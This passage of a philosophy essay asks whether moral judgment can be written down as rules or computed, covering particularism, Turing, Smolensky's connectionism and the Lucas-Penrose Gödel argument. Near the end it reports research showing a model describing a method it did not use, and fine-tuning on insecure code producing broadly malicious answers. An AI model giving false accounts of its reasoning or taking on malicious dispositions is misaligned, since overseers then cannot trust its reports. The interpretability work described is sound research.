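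They also tested whether experts calculate. The chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding numbers read aloud to him at about one a second, and he more than held his own. This was one player in an informal trial, but it suggests that strong chess needs little conscious analysis. It does not show what Kaplan's brain was doing without his awareness. Seo and Thorson suggest that a person catching a ball uses rules learned in infancy that he could not articulate, and the Dreyfus model does not rule out that chess players also use rules they could not articulate.

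The Dreyfuses later extended their model to ethics, where experts are harder to identify. A chess player who misjudges a position soon loses the game, but people who give bad moral advice may never find out that it was bad. Over the years they may become more fluent without their judgment improving.

### McDowell on why virtue has no code

McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) gives the most influential modern argument that moral knowledge cannot be written down as rules. In his main example, a kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and acts for that reason. McDowell compares this sensitivity to perception and counts it as knowledge. Sparing one person's feelings can be wrong when another person has a right at stake, and someone who cannot tell when it is wrong is not fully kind. A fully kind person therefore also needs a sense of fairness and, by the same reasoning,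 every other virtue.

Even if virtue is knowledge, McDowell finds it quite implausible that any reasonably adult moral outlook could be written down as a set of universal principles that, together with the facts of a case, logically imply what to do. However subtle the code, he argues, "cases would inevitably turn up" in which applying it mechanically would seem wrong to the person who wrote it. She need not have changed her mind, since the code was never equivalent to her view.

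In one of McDowell's examples, someone misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. She cares about her friends and has noticed that this one needs comfort. These two facts make her action intelligible, but they don't explain why she acted on this concern rather than on others she probably had, such as a promise to the host. A ranking of her concerns would explain it, but McDowell denies that anyone could draw up a ranking in advance that covers every predicament. She acted as she did because her friend's trouble stood out to her as the fact that mattered. To understand her, we have to see the situation as she did, or at least be able to imagine seeing it that way.

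McDowell expects the objection that without a principle, there is nothing for a person's moral judgments to be consistent with. In a hard case, someone who has run out of arguments may be left saying "Don't you see?", which seems weak compared with a proof. McDowell replies with Wittgenstein's example of a pupil learning to continue a series of numbers. We are confident that people who have learned to add 2 will write 1002 after 1000, but nobody has inspected a mechanism in their minds that guarantees it. Our confidence rests on people's shared sense of what is similar to what, and on many other interests and reactions they share. A proof depends on these shared responses as much as "Don't you see?" does, though less obviously.

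This is a good answer to the objection, but it does not show that virtue cannot be written down as rules. Adding 2 also depends on shared human responses, yet it has a rule. To support his claim about virtue, McDowell relies on Aristotle's authority and on our experience that moral codes go wrong in unforeseen cases. That experience is strong evidence against any short code but weaker evidence against very long ones.

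McDowell's argument also concerns formulas that could appear in a person's reasons, and it leaves room for other mechanisms. In an aside, he allows that physiology might give a scientist good grounds for predicting how someone will continue a series of numbers. He adds that the prediction would leave something out, since the person might write the right numbers while feeling that sheer habit had taken over from reason. All of this is compatible with a machine that reaches every verdict a virtuous person would reach, though McDowell could still deny that the machine was virtuous.

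### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy took particularism further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes what may be its strongest defensible version, which holds that the rationality of moral thought does not depend on moral principles, though some may be true. On this view, principles are "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need and that may lead people into error. Generalists hold that rational moral thought does depend on principles.

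Dancy's main argument is holism about reasons, the claim that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count for nothing, or against it, in another. The essay *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* recounts two of his examples. Having borrowed something is normally a reason to return it, but if you learn that the lender stole it, returning it to him is wrong. Truthfulness is normally good, but willingly telling a Gestapo agent even the time of day would be regrettable. Dancy thinks reasons for belief work the same way. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

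Generalists can answer many apparent exceptions with an idea from W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross listed a handful of basic duties, including keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, returning favours, helping others and not harming them. He called them *prima facie* duties, meaning that each holds other things being equal. Suppose you break a promise to meet someone because you stopped to save a life. You did the right thing, but the promise still counted, which is why you owe an explanation. The generalist can therefore accept that "always keep your promises" is false and still hold that a promise is always a reason to do what you promised. On this view, whatever counts in favour of an act in one case does so in every case, even when stronger reasons outweigh it.

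Dancy aims his examples at this claim. A follower of Ross may reply that someone who borrows stolen goods from a thief never had a basic duty to return them, only a duty to respect people's property, and the goods are not the thief's property. Particularists can then look for a more basic consideration that counts for an act in one case and against it in another. The pleasure an act gives, for example, is usually a point in its favour, but a torturer's enjoyment makes torture worse. If the generalist answers that only innocent pleasure counts in an act's favour, people will need moral judgment to decide which pleasures are innocent, and the regress starts again.

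Another reply is to build the exceptions into the principle, so that "killing is wrong" becomes "killing is wrong except in self-defence". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, particularists answer that even when such a principle gives the correct verdict, the act is right or wrong because of its own features, not because of the principle. This may be true, but it concerns what makes acts right and gives no reason to think that the verdicts would be hard to write down.

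Holism is compatible with principles. "Having borrowed something is a reason to return it if the lender owns it, and a reason not to if he stole it" is a general rule, even though the same fact can count for or against the act. A programmer could write it in two lines, and a neural network can also learn to reverse the weight it gives a feature. To conclude from holism that moral judgment cannot be codified, particularists also need the premise that no finite list of conditions covers all the reversals.

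Ross's list of duties is less useful to programmers than it looks, because he gave no general ranking of the duties and no formula for weighing them. When they conflict, he left the outcome to judgment, quoting Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception. His principles could therefore all be true without settling what a person or a machine should do in a hard case.

### Learning from a finite number of cases

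Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, raise a different objection, which begins with how our moral verdicts change as we learn more facts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think the act was wrong. We then learn that it was necessary to save a life and decide it was right. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our original verdict. Moral judgments therefore depend on information that we can give in purely descriptive terms.

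We also learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases in rough agreement with other speakers. This is possible only if right acts share some pattern that a learner can pick up. Winning lottery numbers have no pattern, so studying a hundred of them does not help predict the next. If right acts were like that, no amount of moral education would prepare a child for a new case. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that anyone who has mastered a moral term must have learned a pattern in the descriptive facts, and that any form of particularism that denies such a pattern is false.

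McDowell had answered this kind of argument two decades earlier. He agrees that people need remarkably little teaching. A pupil sees a few instances, hears something about why each was the thing to do, and can then handle new ones. But supposing that the pupil has extracted a universal formula makes this no less remarkable, because we would then have to explain how anyone could guess the right formula from so few examples. He thinks it better to say that people share a nature and a way of life, and that such teaching can sharpen their sense of which situations are alike.

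Dancy replied to a version of the charge in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). His critics argue that people learn moral concepts from instances, that the instances must be similar in some way, and that only a generalist can make sense of the similarities. Dancy rejects this inference, and Wittgenstein's remarks about games give a reason to doubt it. Chess resembles draughts and draughts resembles noughts and crosses, but there may be no feature that all games share, and children still learn the word "game". Nate Jackson (2016) agrees that particularism would face a serious objection if it could not explain moral education, and he draws on the philosopher John Dewey to provide that explanation.

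McDowell's reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that learners have a formula in their heads, but the pattern argument does not depend on that assumption. Only light and sound reach a child's eyes and ears, without moral labels, and something in them must lead the child to judge new cases much as other people do. Games do have a pattern in this sense, though it is one of overlapping resemblances. The argument is therefore convincing, but it leaves open how complicated the pattern is.

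*Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* calls a standard "surveyable" if it is limited in length and complexity. If right acts share a pattern that is too complicated to survey, McDowell is correct that nobody could write it down as rules, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith are correct that there is something to learn. A machine would not need the pattern to be surveyable, but it might need something like the human background that makes the pattern easy for a child to pick up.

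### From uncodifiable judgment to a limit on machines

The mathematician Byers and the moral theorist Schleifer compare moral judgment to the card game bridge in *Mathematics, Morality & Machines*, a 2010 essay in the magazine *Philosophy Now*. During the bidding before a hand is played, strong players notice almost imperceptible pauses when others bid or decline to, a skill known as "table feel". Byers and Schleifer hold that this kind of judgment is not algorithmic, so computers will never play high-level bridge as people do. In their view, ethics depends on it too. Everyone accepts that cruelty is wrong, so a cruel punishment is wrong, but someone has to read the situation to decide whether a particular punishment was cruel, and that is the hard part.

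The essay is right about where the difficulty lies, but it assumes what it needs to prove. Byers and Schleifer infer that because judgment goes beyond rules that players could state, it goes beyond anything a computer could execute. Yet a machine can time a pause in the bidding. They also argue that algorithms work only where there is no conflict or ambiguity, while morality is full of both. But a program can weigh conflicting considerations without contradicting itself, just as a judge can hear two incompatible witnesses and give a coherent verdict. Their other example of a skill that computers would never acquire was language. By 2024, even a philosopher who shares their doubts about moral machines counted text generation among the seemingly uncodifiable skills that neural networks had largely learned.

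A more careful argument concerns how programmers could give a machine moral concepts at all. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan considers three options and finds a problem with each. One is to fix the meaning of every moral term. But a machine that takes respect for people to mean never using physical force on anyone who is not doing physical damage could not drag a man off an unsafe bridge. Adding exceptions would not solve the problem, because people disagree about what the exceptions are.

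Programmers can instead let the machine choose between interpretations, as people do, but people also abuse this freedom. Arvan imagines a psychopath who watches an enemy drown and tells himself that he has not killed anyone, only failed to help. A machine with the same freedom might find loopholes its designers did not foresee. The remaining option is to let the machine learn moral concepts from human behaviour, but that behaviour includes lying and cruelty. Arvan cites a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist and genocidal speech from the public in less than a day.

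He applies the argument to GenEth, a program by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson that generalises ethical principles from cases judged by ethicists. Its answers matched those of five ethicists on 88 per cent of 24 multiple-choice questions. Arvan objects that the cases were easy, such as whether a car should take control from its driver to avoid a bale of hay. He also objects to the scoring, because a system whose verdicts match people's 99 per cent of the time is unacceptable if the rest are monstrous. This is a sound criticism of agreement rates as a measure of moral competence. But Arvan does not think the three-way dilemma is permanent. He believes people escape it by imagining possible pasts and futures from different points of view and negotiating with one another over what moral terms should cover. He thinks machines built to do the same might do it more reliably than we do.

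Graff (2024) draws the most direct argument against machines from the tradition of Aristotle and McDowell. He defines moral sensitivity as the practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally and how. On his account, this skill cannot be written down as rules, is acquired through guided practice, and works more like perception than inference. Graff asks only whether a machine could reliably do the right thing, leaving aside whether it would be conscious or responsible.

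He argues against explicit-rule systems with the example of a robot that reminds an elderly man to take his medicine. If the man refuses, whether the robot should alert his family depends on how clearly he is thinking, how serious the risk is, whether his relatives are overbearing, and much else. Rules can refer only to types of feature that can recur, but relationships between people are in important respects unique. A rule that mentions "appropriately concerned relatives" doesn't solve this, because the program would still have to recognize appropriate concern, which relatives show through tone of voice, frequency of visits and countless other things. People make mistakes too, but we can correct a person by drawing her attention to what she overlooked, whereas adding a rule to a program fixes one error without making the program more sensitive in general.

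This objection doesn't apply to learned systems, since a neural network can extract features that no programmer has listed. Graff therefore turns to Wittgenstein's example of the pupil. Any finite set of training examples is compatible with indefinitely many ways to continue. Children continue as we do because they share our biology and upbringing, which lets them see the point of an example. A network gets only the example and a label, such as "wrong". The robot might learn to stop a patient who must avoid gluten from buying bread, without learning that the purpose is to prevent harm. It would then also stop him from buying gluten-free bread when that came on the market. Graff points to image classifiers that do very well on test pictures but change their answer from "panda" to "gibbon" after an alteration that people would consider meaningless.

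He considers the reply that more training data would solve the problem, as it largely has for pictures and text. He argues that moral situations are harder because sounds, gestures and years of shared memories may matter, and these are hard to turn into training data. Society also keeps changing, so new cases will fall outside the old examples. Both are real engineering difficulties, but they are matters of degree.

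Graff's main conclusion is that we could not reliably predict whether a learned system would do the right thing, though he accepts that it could in principle do so as well as good people do, or better. We judge people by the reasons they give and how they respond to correction, and he thinks these are evidence only between beings who share a form of life. McDowell did not intend Wittgenstein's example to make anyone doubt how other people will go on, so the doubt about machines has to come entirely from their lack of this shared background. Graff also writes that we cannot ask a neural network to imagine a situation from someone else's point of view, but anyone can now ask a language model to do this and get a reasoned answer. The answer may not reliably predict what the model will do next, but researchers can test that by comparing what it says with how it behaves in new cases.

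## The reply that intuition is computation below the level of stated rules

Skilled people often cannot say how they reach a verdict, and the rules they do give tend to fail on unforeseen cases. Mechanists can accept both points and reply that the verdict still comes from computation, in steps too small and too unlike reasons for anyone to report. Turing made a version of this reply long before neural networks could illustrate it.

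### Turing on rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered what he called the argument from informality of behaviour. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both appear together. She may decide it is safest to stop, but that may cause another problem later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even those involving traffic lights.

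He thought people argued from this, roughly, that we would be no better than machines if each of us had a definite set of rules of conduct to live by, and that we are not machines because we have no such rules. The conclusion does not follow, because living by rules of conduct may be only one way to be a machine. Similarly, rain makes a street wet, but a street may be wet without rain because a pipe has burst.

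Turing suspected that people were confusing rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is a precept that a person can be conscious of and act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights". A law of behaviour is a law of nature applied to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". The argument becomes valid if we replace rules of conduct with laws of behaviour, because laws of behaviour govern every machine. But it then needs the premise that no complete set of these laws governs what people do, which is much harder to establish. We can show that our rules of conduct are incomplete just by thinking of a case they do not cover. Laws of behaviour can be found only by scientific observation, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which we could say that we had searched enough to rule out a complete set.

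He had also written a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for an untried number. The program followed exact rules that he had written, but someone who saw only the outputs could have searched for a thousand years without finding the rules. So if psychologists cannot find the laws behind a nurse's judgment, that is weak evidence that there are none.

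Turing proposed that engineers write a simple program, like a child's mind, rather than write an adult mind line by line. People would then educate the program, partly through rewards and punishments. This raises the puzzle of how a machine's rules can change if they are supposed to describe completely how it will react to any history. Turing answered that the basic rules stay fixed while learning changes lesser rules that are only temporarily valid, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. He also expected the teacher to know little about what was happening inside the machine, but to be able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

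### Subcognition

Early research on artificial intelligence mostly took a different approach. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave the field its name, rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it" (quoted in Rapaport). The conjecture does not specify which terms the description should use. Many programs of the following decades used a human expert's terms, such as goals, moves or symptoms, and applied rules to symbols that stood for them.

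In the technical report *Artificial Intelligence: Subcognition as Computation*, Douglas Hofstadter (1982) argued that this was the wrong level. He was disputing a remark by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the rule-based approach, that everything of interest in cognition happens above 100 milliseconds, about the time it takes you to recognise your mother. Hofstadter held that the interesting part happens in less time than that, because it includes how you recognise her at all. Subcognition is his name for the many small events that together make up a thought but are not themselves thoughts.

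His research group at Indiana University, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, compares the brain to an ant colony and thinking to the parallel activity of enzymes in a cell. Some ant colonies settle on the shorter of two paths to food even though no ant compares the two. Each ant leaves a scent and follows the scent it finds, and scent builds up faster on the shorter path.

The group builds programs for very small artificial domains. Copycat, which Hofstadter developed with Melanie Mitchell, works on strings of letters. One problem is how to change xyz in the same way that abc changes to abd. Copycat can't simply replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, because z has no successor and the program's alphabet does not start again at a. The program runs many tiny procedures, partly at random. One may mark two neighbouring letters as consecutive, another may tentatively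 group them, and another may break up a group that does not fit. On some runs, Copycat treats xyz as a mirror image of abc, starting at z and running backwards, and produces wyz.

Nobody wrote a rule telling Copycat to look for mirror images when it reaches the end of the alphabet. It has to find what counts as going on in the same way, the question Wittgenstein raised about the pupil who adds 2. But the demonstration is modest, because Copycat's designers chose the world of letters and gave the program concepts such as "successor" and "opposite", whereas nobody gives a child a finished list of the concepts that matter in ethics.

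### Smolensky's sub-symbolic paradigm

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) uses connectionism, the modeling of the mind with neural networks, to make the idea of subcognition more exact. He distinguishes a "conscious rule interpreter", which follows instructions one at a time as a novice does, from an "intuitive processor". Instructions are a good way for a culture to hold knowledge because many people can access them and check whether a conclusion follows, and beginners can use them before they have any experience. Science and law depend on these advantages. The knowledge in an expert's head has none of them, so Smolensky sees no reason to assume that it also takes the form of instructions.

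He therefore rejects the theory that intuition consists in following unconscious rules about the concepts we consciously use. He instead describes the intuitive processor as a network of units. Its state is a list of numbers, one for each unit, which change as the units influence one another through weighted connections. A concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, for example, trained a network to form the past tense of English verbs. It represented "go" as a pattern over many features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", which nobody would give as a reason for saying "went".

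Smolensky's central hypothesis is that we can describe intuition completely and precisely only at the level of the units. He thinks descriptions in terms of rules and reasons are approximations, much as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics well enough for everyday objects. Suppose that "she keeps her promises unless someone would be badly hurt" describes a woman's conduct for years, and then one day she breaks a promise for some other reason. On Smolensky's view, her judgment need not have gone wrong. The rule approximately described her conduct but never produced it, and in this case the approximation failed. This would explain McDowell's observation that applying any moral code eventually seems wrong in some case, even to the code's author.

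Smolensky accepts that a digital computer, which follows symbolic rules, can simulate any such network, and that such networks can simulate a digital computer. A critic may say that none of this is new, then. But the symbols in the simulation stand for activity levels and weights, not for promises or injuries. Smolensky disputes that a complete account of thinking could be given in terms of promises and injuries, and the simulation does not provide one.

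The theory also suggests how people stop using the rules they were taught. A learner stores a rule as a pattern of activity, recalls it when a situation fits, and acts on it. Each use strengthens connections that lead straight from the situation to the response. With enough practice, she responds by this direct route before the rule comes to mind. The Dreyfuses described the same change in drivers and chess players, and on this theory it results from computation.

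Smolensky admitted that he had little evidence for preferring networks. He called the preference a "hunch", thought a substantial test of it was at least a decade away, and said it was far from clear that networks could perform high-level cognitive tasks. McCarthy (1987), in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, found a level between symbols and neurons "plausible enough to be worth exploring". This was a notable concession, since John McCarthy had co-written the Dartmouth proposal and favoured logic as the language of artificial intelligence. The doubt about what networks can do is now much weaker, because language models are neural networks and can hold a conversation or write a program. Their success does not show whether human intuition works in this way.

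### Algorithms that guarantee nothing

Penrose's argument is about algorithms that establish mathematical truths without error. The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that an algorithm can be good at something without being guaranteed to succeed. He used chess as his example in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). An essay at Serendip Studio summarises the passage.

Chess is a finite game, so in principle an algorithm could play it perfectly by working backwards from every possible final position, but there are far too many positions for any computer to do this. A practical chess program looks some moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches by rough measures such as the value of the remaining pieces, and stops exploring lines that look bad. These methods are heuristics, or rules of thumb that usually help but sometimes mislead. The program is still an algorithm, because the computer executes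 every step exactly, but it is not an algorithm for checkmate, because it may lose.

This chess program owes its superb skill at achieving checkmate to an algorithm, even though no practical algorithm is guaranteed to achieve checkmate. It would be a mistake to infer from the lack of a guaranteed algorithm that the program's skill is not algorithmic. Dennett thinks Penrose makes the same mistake about mathematicians. Their brains may run algorithms that evolved for other purposes and produce mathematical insight as a by-product. Similarly, a person's good moral judgment could come from many heuristics, none of which guarantees a right answer. Penrose had already considered error-prone algorithms and found them implausible as an account of mathematics, and he claims that his Gödel argument also covers systems that learn.

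This reply works only if the mechanist accepts that the heuristics can lead to false conclusions. Tomasik (2014), in *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, tried to avoid that concession. He suggested that when people see that a Gödel sentence is true, their brains are matching patterns, which is nothing like deriving the sentence in a formal system, so the theorem does not apply. He later withdrew the suggestion. The difficulty is that, for Lucas, a theorem is anything the machine produces as true by any method, including pattern-matching.

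Dennett also used chess to question the contrast between human insight and mechanical search. After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, many commentators said its methods were entirely unlike his. In *Higher Games*, published in MIT Technology Review, Dennett replied that Kasparov's brain is also, "so far as we know", a massively parallel search engine with excellent heuristics for ignoring unpromising moves. The qualification matters because nobody has observed the unconscious search he describes.

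### A network that recognises cruel pleasure

A very small network can handle a feature that counts for an act in one case and against it in another. Let *p* be 1 if the person performing an act enjoys it and 0 if not. Let *s* be 1 if the act consists of making someone suffer and 0 if not. We want the network to score what the pleasure contributes to our moral assessment of the act: +1 for innocent pleasure, −1 for cruel pleasure and 0 if there is no pleasure. An act that scores 0 may still be terrible for other reasons.

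The simplest network multiplies *p* by a weight *a*, multiplies *s* by a weight *b*, and adds the results. Singing for fun has *p* = 1 and *s* = 0 and should score +1, so *a* must be 1. A guard who flogs a prisoner under orders and hates it has *p* = 0 and *s* = 1. There is no pleasure to count, so the score should be 0 and *b* must be 0. A guard who enjoys the flogging has *p* = 1 and *s* = 1, so his score is *a* + *b* = 1, the same as the singer's. It should be −1, so no fixed pair of weights gives all the right scores. Adding a constant would not help, because an act with neither pleasure nor suffering must score 0, which means the constant must be 0.

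Putting another unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This hidden unit, *h*, adds *p* and *s* and gives 1 if the total is more than 1.5 and 0 otherwise, so it is 1 only when both features are present. The output is *p* − 2*h*.

| Act | *p* | *s* | *h* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a form without enjoying it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Singing for fun | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
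| Flogging a prisoner and hating it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flogging a prisoner and enjoying it | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The network needs a hidden unit because of the inputs we chose. If *s* had meant "the pleasure comes from another person's suffering", it could be 1 only when *p* was 1, and the weights 1 and −2 on *p* and *s* would have been enough. But whoever supplied that input would already have recognised the pleasure as cruel. With the cruder inputs, the hidden unit has to detect the cruelty. We chose its weights by hand here, but training normally sets them. As Smolensky points out, nobody specifies what a learning network's hidden units should compute.

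In this example, pleasure raises the score of singing and lowers the score of flogging, so it counts for one act and against the other, as Dancy's holism allows. The arithmetic also fits the answer a follower of Ross could give, that the weight on *p* is always +1 and cruelty outweighs it.

This network's behaviour can also be stated as a short rule: pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in making someone suffer. An explicit-rule system could therefore do everything this network does. The difference appears in larger networks. Among 1,000 yes-or-no features there are 499,500 pairs that might interact as *p* and *s* do, and about 166 million groups of three. If each feature feeds into each of 1,000 hidden units, the network has a million weights in that layer alone. A laptop can do the multiplications in a fraction of a second, but a printout of the weights would not state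 a principle. Training would probably not give cruel pleasure its own unit, and the distinction might depend on hundreds of units that also helped to draw other distinctions. A patient observer could still describe in words what the network usually does, but there might be no short way to state the exceptions.

A network's size alone does not guarantee good verdicts. A thousand yes-or-no features can be combined in more than 10^300 ways, and training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The network will do well on new cases only if the right verdicts follow a pattern it can learn from the old ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued there must be such a pattern.

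### Why uncodifiable does not mean uncomputable

A large trained network produces its verdicts through a finite list of exact steps, so they are computable, but nobody could understand or apply those steps as principles. Even if McDowell is right that nobody could write down what a virtuous person knows, a machine might still be able to reach her verdicts.

Smolensky's own networks, however, are continuous systems, which he describes with differential equations, and he thought they might even challenge the claim that Turing machines can carry out every well-defined computation. The networks engineers use today run on digital computers, which store each number to a limited number of digits, so they are algorithms in Turing's sense, whether or not brains are.

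The argument shows only that human moral judgment may be computable. It might still be uncomputable, or computable only by a network too large for anyone to build or train. But someone who holds either view needs a reason other than the failure of moral codes, because the codes would fail in the same way if a large network produced our judgments.

### Verdicts without reasons

One objection is that a network may match our verdicts without grasping the reasons for them, which can be a serious problem in ethics. Suppose that in every training example of cruel pleasure, someone laughs while someone else screams. The network might learn to respond only to laughter and screams. It would then correctly label a guard who laughs at a flogging as cruel, but it would also label a family on a roller coaster as cruel and miss a torturer who works in silence.

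The mechanist can reply that we can test for this difference. If a network gives the right verdict on the roller coaster, the silent torturer and many other cases designed to mislead it, the theory that it responds only to noise becomes hard to believe. Someone who understands a reason can explain it to others, apply it to new kinds of questions and withdraw a verdict when the facts turn out to be different. We can test machines for these abilities too.

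A harder objection is about trust. We expect a judge to give reasons so that other people can check them, and Smolensky counts this kind of checking among the advantages of written knowledge. A network that gives only a verdict leaves them no reasons to check. Turing's Manchester program, which supported the mechanist earlier, supports the objection here, because someone could have collected thousands of its replies and still been unable to predict the next. A long record of good verdicts is better evidence than those replies when new cases resemble old ones, but it may be weak evidence when they do not. Smolensky suggests combining the two kinds of processing, so that in a mathematical proof intuition would propose the steps and the rule interpreter would verify them. This works in mathematics because mathematicians agree on what makes a step valid. In ethics, a rule could block some proposals,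 such as any plan that involves lying to a patient, but if morality cannot be codified, no set of rules could verify all the others.

Language models may still have this problem even though they give reasons when asked, because those reasons may not describe how the model reached its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, traces how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total while another determined that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the standard method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method gives the right answer, but the model had not used it. A model's explanation of a moral verdict could be false in the same way, and the error would be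 harder to detect because there is no standard method to compare the explanation with.

Researchers can sometimes learn about a model's dispositions without relying on what it says about itself. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI did so in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Earlier work had found that a language model given further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, may also start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after such training and found several patterns connected with the change. They called the most influential one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original model made the answers worse, and suppressing it in the retrained model improved them. The experiments tested how a model behaves, which may differ from how it judges a moral case, but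 they suggest that a disposition as general as malice can exist in a network as a pattern of activity that nobody wrote in as a rule. The label "toxic persona" describes what the pattern seems to do, and on Smolensky's view any such label is only an approximation.

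## Whether the Gödel argument reaches fallible and learning reasoners

Gödel's theorem applies to consistent systems that someone can specify exactly. Trained networks make mistakes, and nobody can read their weights as a list of axioms. The same may be true of human brains. Lucas and Penrose therefore have to show that the theorem also has consequences for reasoners that make mistakes and that learned what they know.

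Consistency matters most, because a Gödel sentence is true only if its system is consistent. Consistency also guarantees that if a system with enough arithmetic proves that a program never stops, the program never stops. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, credits this observation to Hilbert. Suppose such a system proved that a program never stops, when in fact it stops after 1,000 steps. The system could also prove that the program stops, by working through those steps, so it would be inconsistent.

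### Establishing that a machine is consistent

A person can assert the Gödel sentence G of a machine M only after establishing that M is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that we may be unable to establish M's consistency even if M is consistent. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, gives the example of NF, a set theory that Quine devised. When Krajewski wrote, logicians did not know whether NF was consistent. They could write down the arithmetical sentence that expresses its consistency, and they understood Gödel's proof, but neither helped them decide whether the sentence was true.

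Lucas replies that a mechanist who proposes M as a model of the mind has to vouch for its consistency. If the mechanist hesitates, Lucas asks whether M can prove its own Gödel sentence, G. If it can, M is inconsistent and so can't model a rational mind. If it can't, M must be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, and Lucas can then assert G. Krajewski answers that the mechanist may not know whether M can prove G. No algorithm can list exactly the consistent machines, so a mechanist who could always tell which machines are consistent would already have the uncomputable powers that Lucas wants to prove minds have. A program could also apply Lucas's test to M and draw the same conclusions.

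Krajewski also proves a theorem about anyone who tries to defeat machines systematically. Suppose that all the Turing machines are numbered M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and that the challenger has a mechanical method, like Gödel's construction, that takes a machine's number and returns an arithmetical statement. For every consistent machine, the method returns a statement that the machine does not produce. Suppose also that the set of all the method's answers is consistent. Since the method is mechanical, some machine Mₖ produces exactly this set. Mₖ is then consistent, so the method must answer it with a statement outside the set, but every answer is in the set by definition. The set is therefore inconsistent, and a challenger who asserts all his answers contradicts himself. By a parallel proof, a challenger who undertakes to answer only the sound machines, as Penrose does, gives at least one false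 answer.

The theorem does not show that the mind is a machine, nor does Krajewski claim it does. Lucas could escape it by answering only the machines he sees to be consistent, using a judgment that no program captures. Mathematicians may well have such a judgment, but Lucas would then be assuming what his argument was supposed to prove.

### A machine that nobody could survey

In 1967 Paul Benacerraf replied to Lucas that the mind may be a machine even if we cannot find out which one. Krajewski illustrates this with a colony of robots on the Moon that evolve over many generations until one of them, Luke, has exactly Lucas's mathematical powers. Luke is a Turing machine, but his program is too intricate for anyone to work out which one. Lucas can say that if Luke is consistent, Luke's Gödel sentence is true, but Luke can say the same about himself and about Lucas.

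In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers points out that learning from brain scientists which system we are, as we might one day, would not save Lucas's argument, because the scientists would rely on observation. Gödel's theorem limits what a system F can prove with its own resources, so F could learn of its own consistency from outside evidence without contradiction. Penrose's "I am F" argument, in which the mathematician merely supposes that F contains all her methods of proof, would avoid this objection if it worked.

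Penrose finds it far-fetched that our algorithm is unknown to us, or that we know it but do not recognise it as ours. According to Krajewski, Putnam complained in a 1995 review that Penrose had overlooked the possibility of a program whose full text we have but cannot understand. Large commercial programs are often like this, since nobody can say everything they will do. Penrose expects our algorithm to be more transparent because mathematicians build their proofs from simple and obvious steps. Krajewski thinks this expectation is the unstated premise of the whole argument. Gödel's theorem would refute mechanism if every system equivalent to human mathematics consisted of axioms and rules that people could see to be correct, but an algorithm in the brain need not resemble the proofs that a mathematician writes down.

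### Reasoners that make mistakes

The mind might also be an inconsistent machine. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, and nobody published the mistake in it until 1890. McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, says that the mathematical community was in a state of contradiction for those eleven years, and he sees no reason to think any other period is immune. (The star is Penrose's mark for assertions a reasoner regards as unassailable.) The four-colour theorem is true, and mathematicians were wrong only to accept a step in Kempe's proof. But a reasoner that accepts a bad step in one proof may use it to reach a false conclusion in another.

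Penrose counts this among the errors that mathematicians can correct, and he points out that Kempe's attempt supplied an important part of Appel and Haken's 1976 proof. He warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, "the whole edifice of scientific understanding would come crashing to the ground". This warning is exaggerated. Feferman reports that a system no more doubtful than the standard axioms for whole numbers is apparently enough for all the mathematics used in science. A contradiction in the higher parts of set theory would not affect that system, just as everyday mathematics continued when logicians found paradoxes in set theory over a century ago.

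McDermott's more important point is that "formal system" can mean two things. A computer is a formal system in the sense that exact rules take it from one state to the next, but its outputs need not be the theorems of a consistent theory. He imagines a program that answers any statement P by printing "P and not-P". A description of the computer's states would be consistent, because the machine is never in two states at once, but everything it prints is a contradiction. So if someone convinced me that a program was the one in my head, I would still have no reason to conclude that it was always right, and Penrose's "I am F" argument needs that conclusion.

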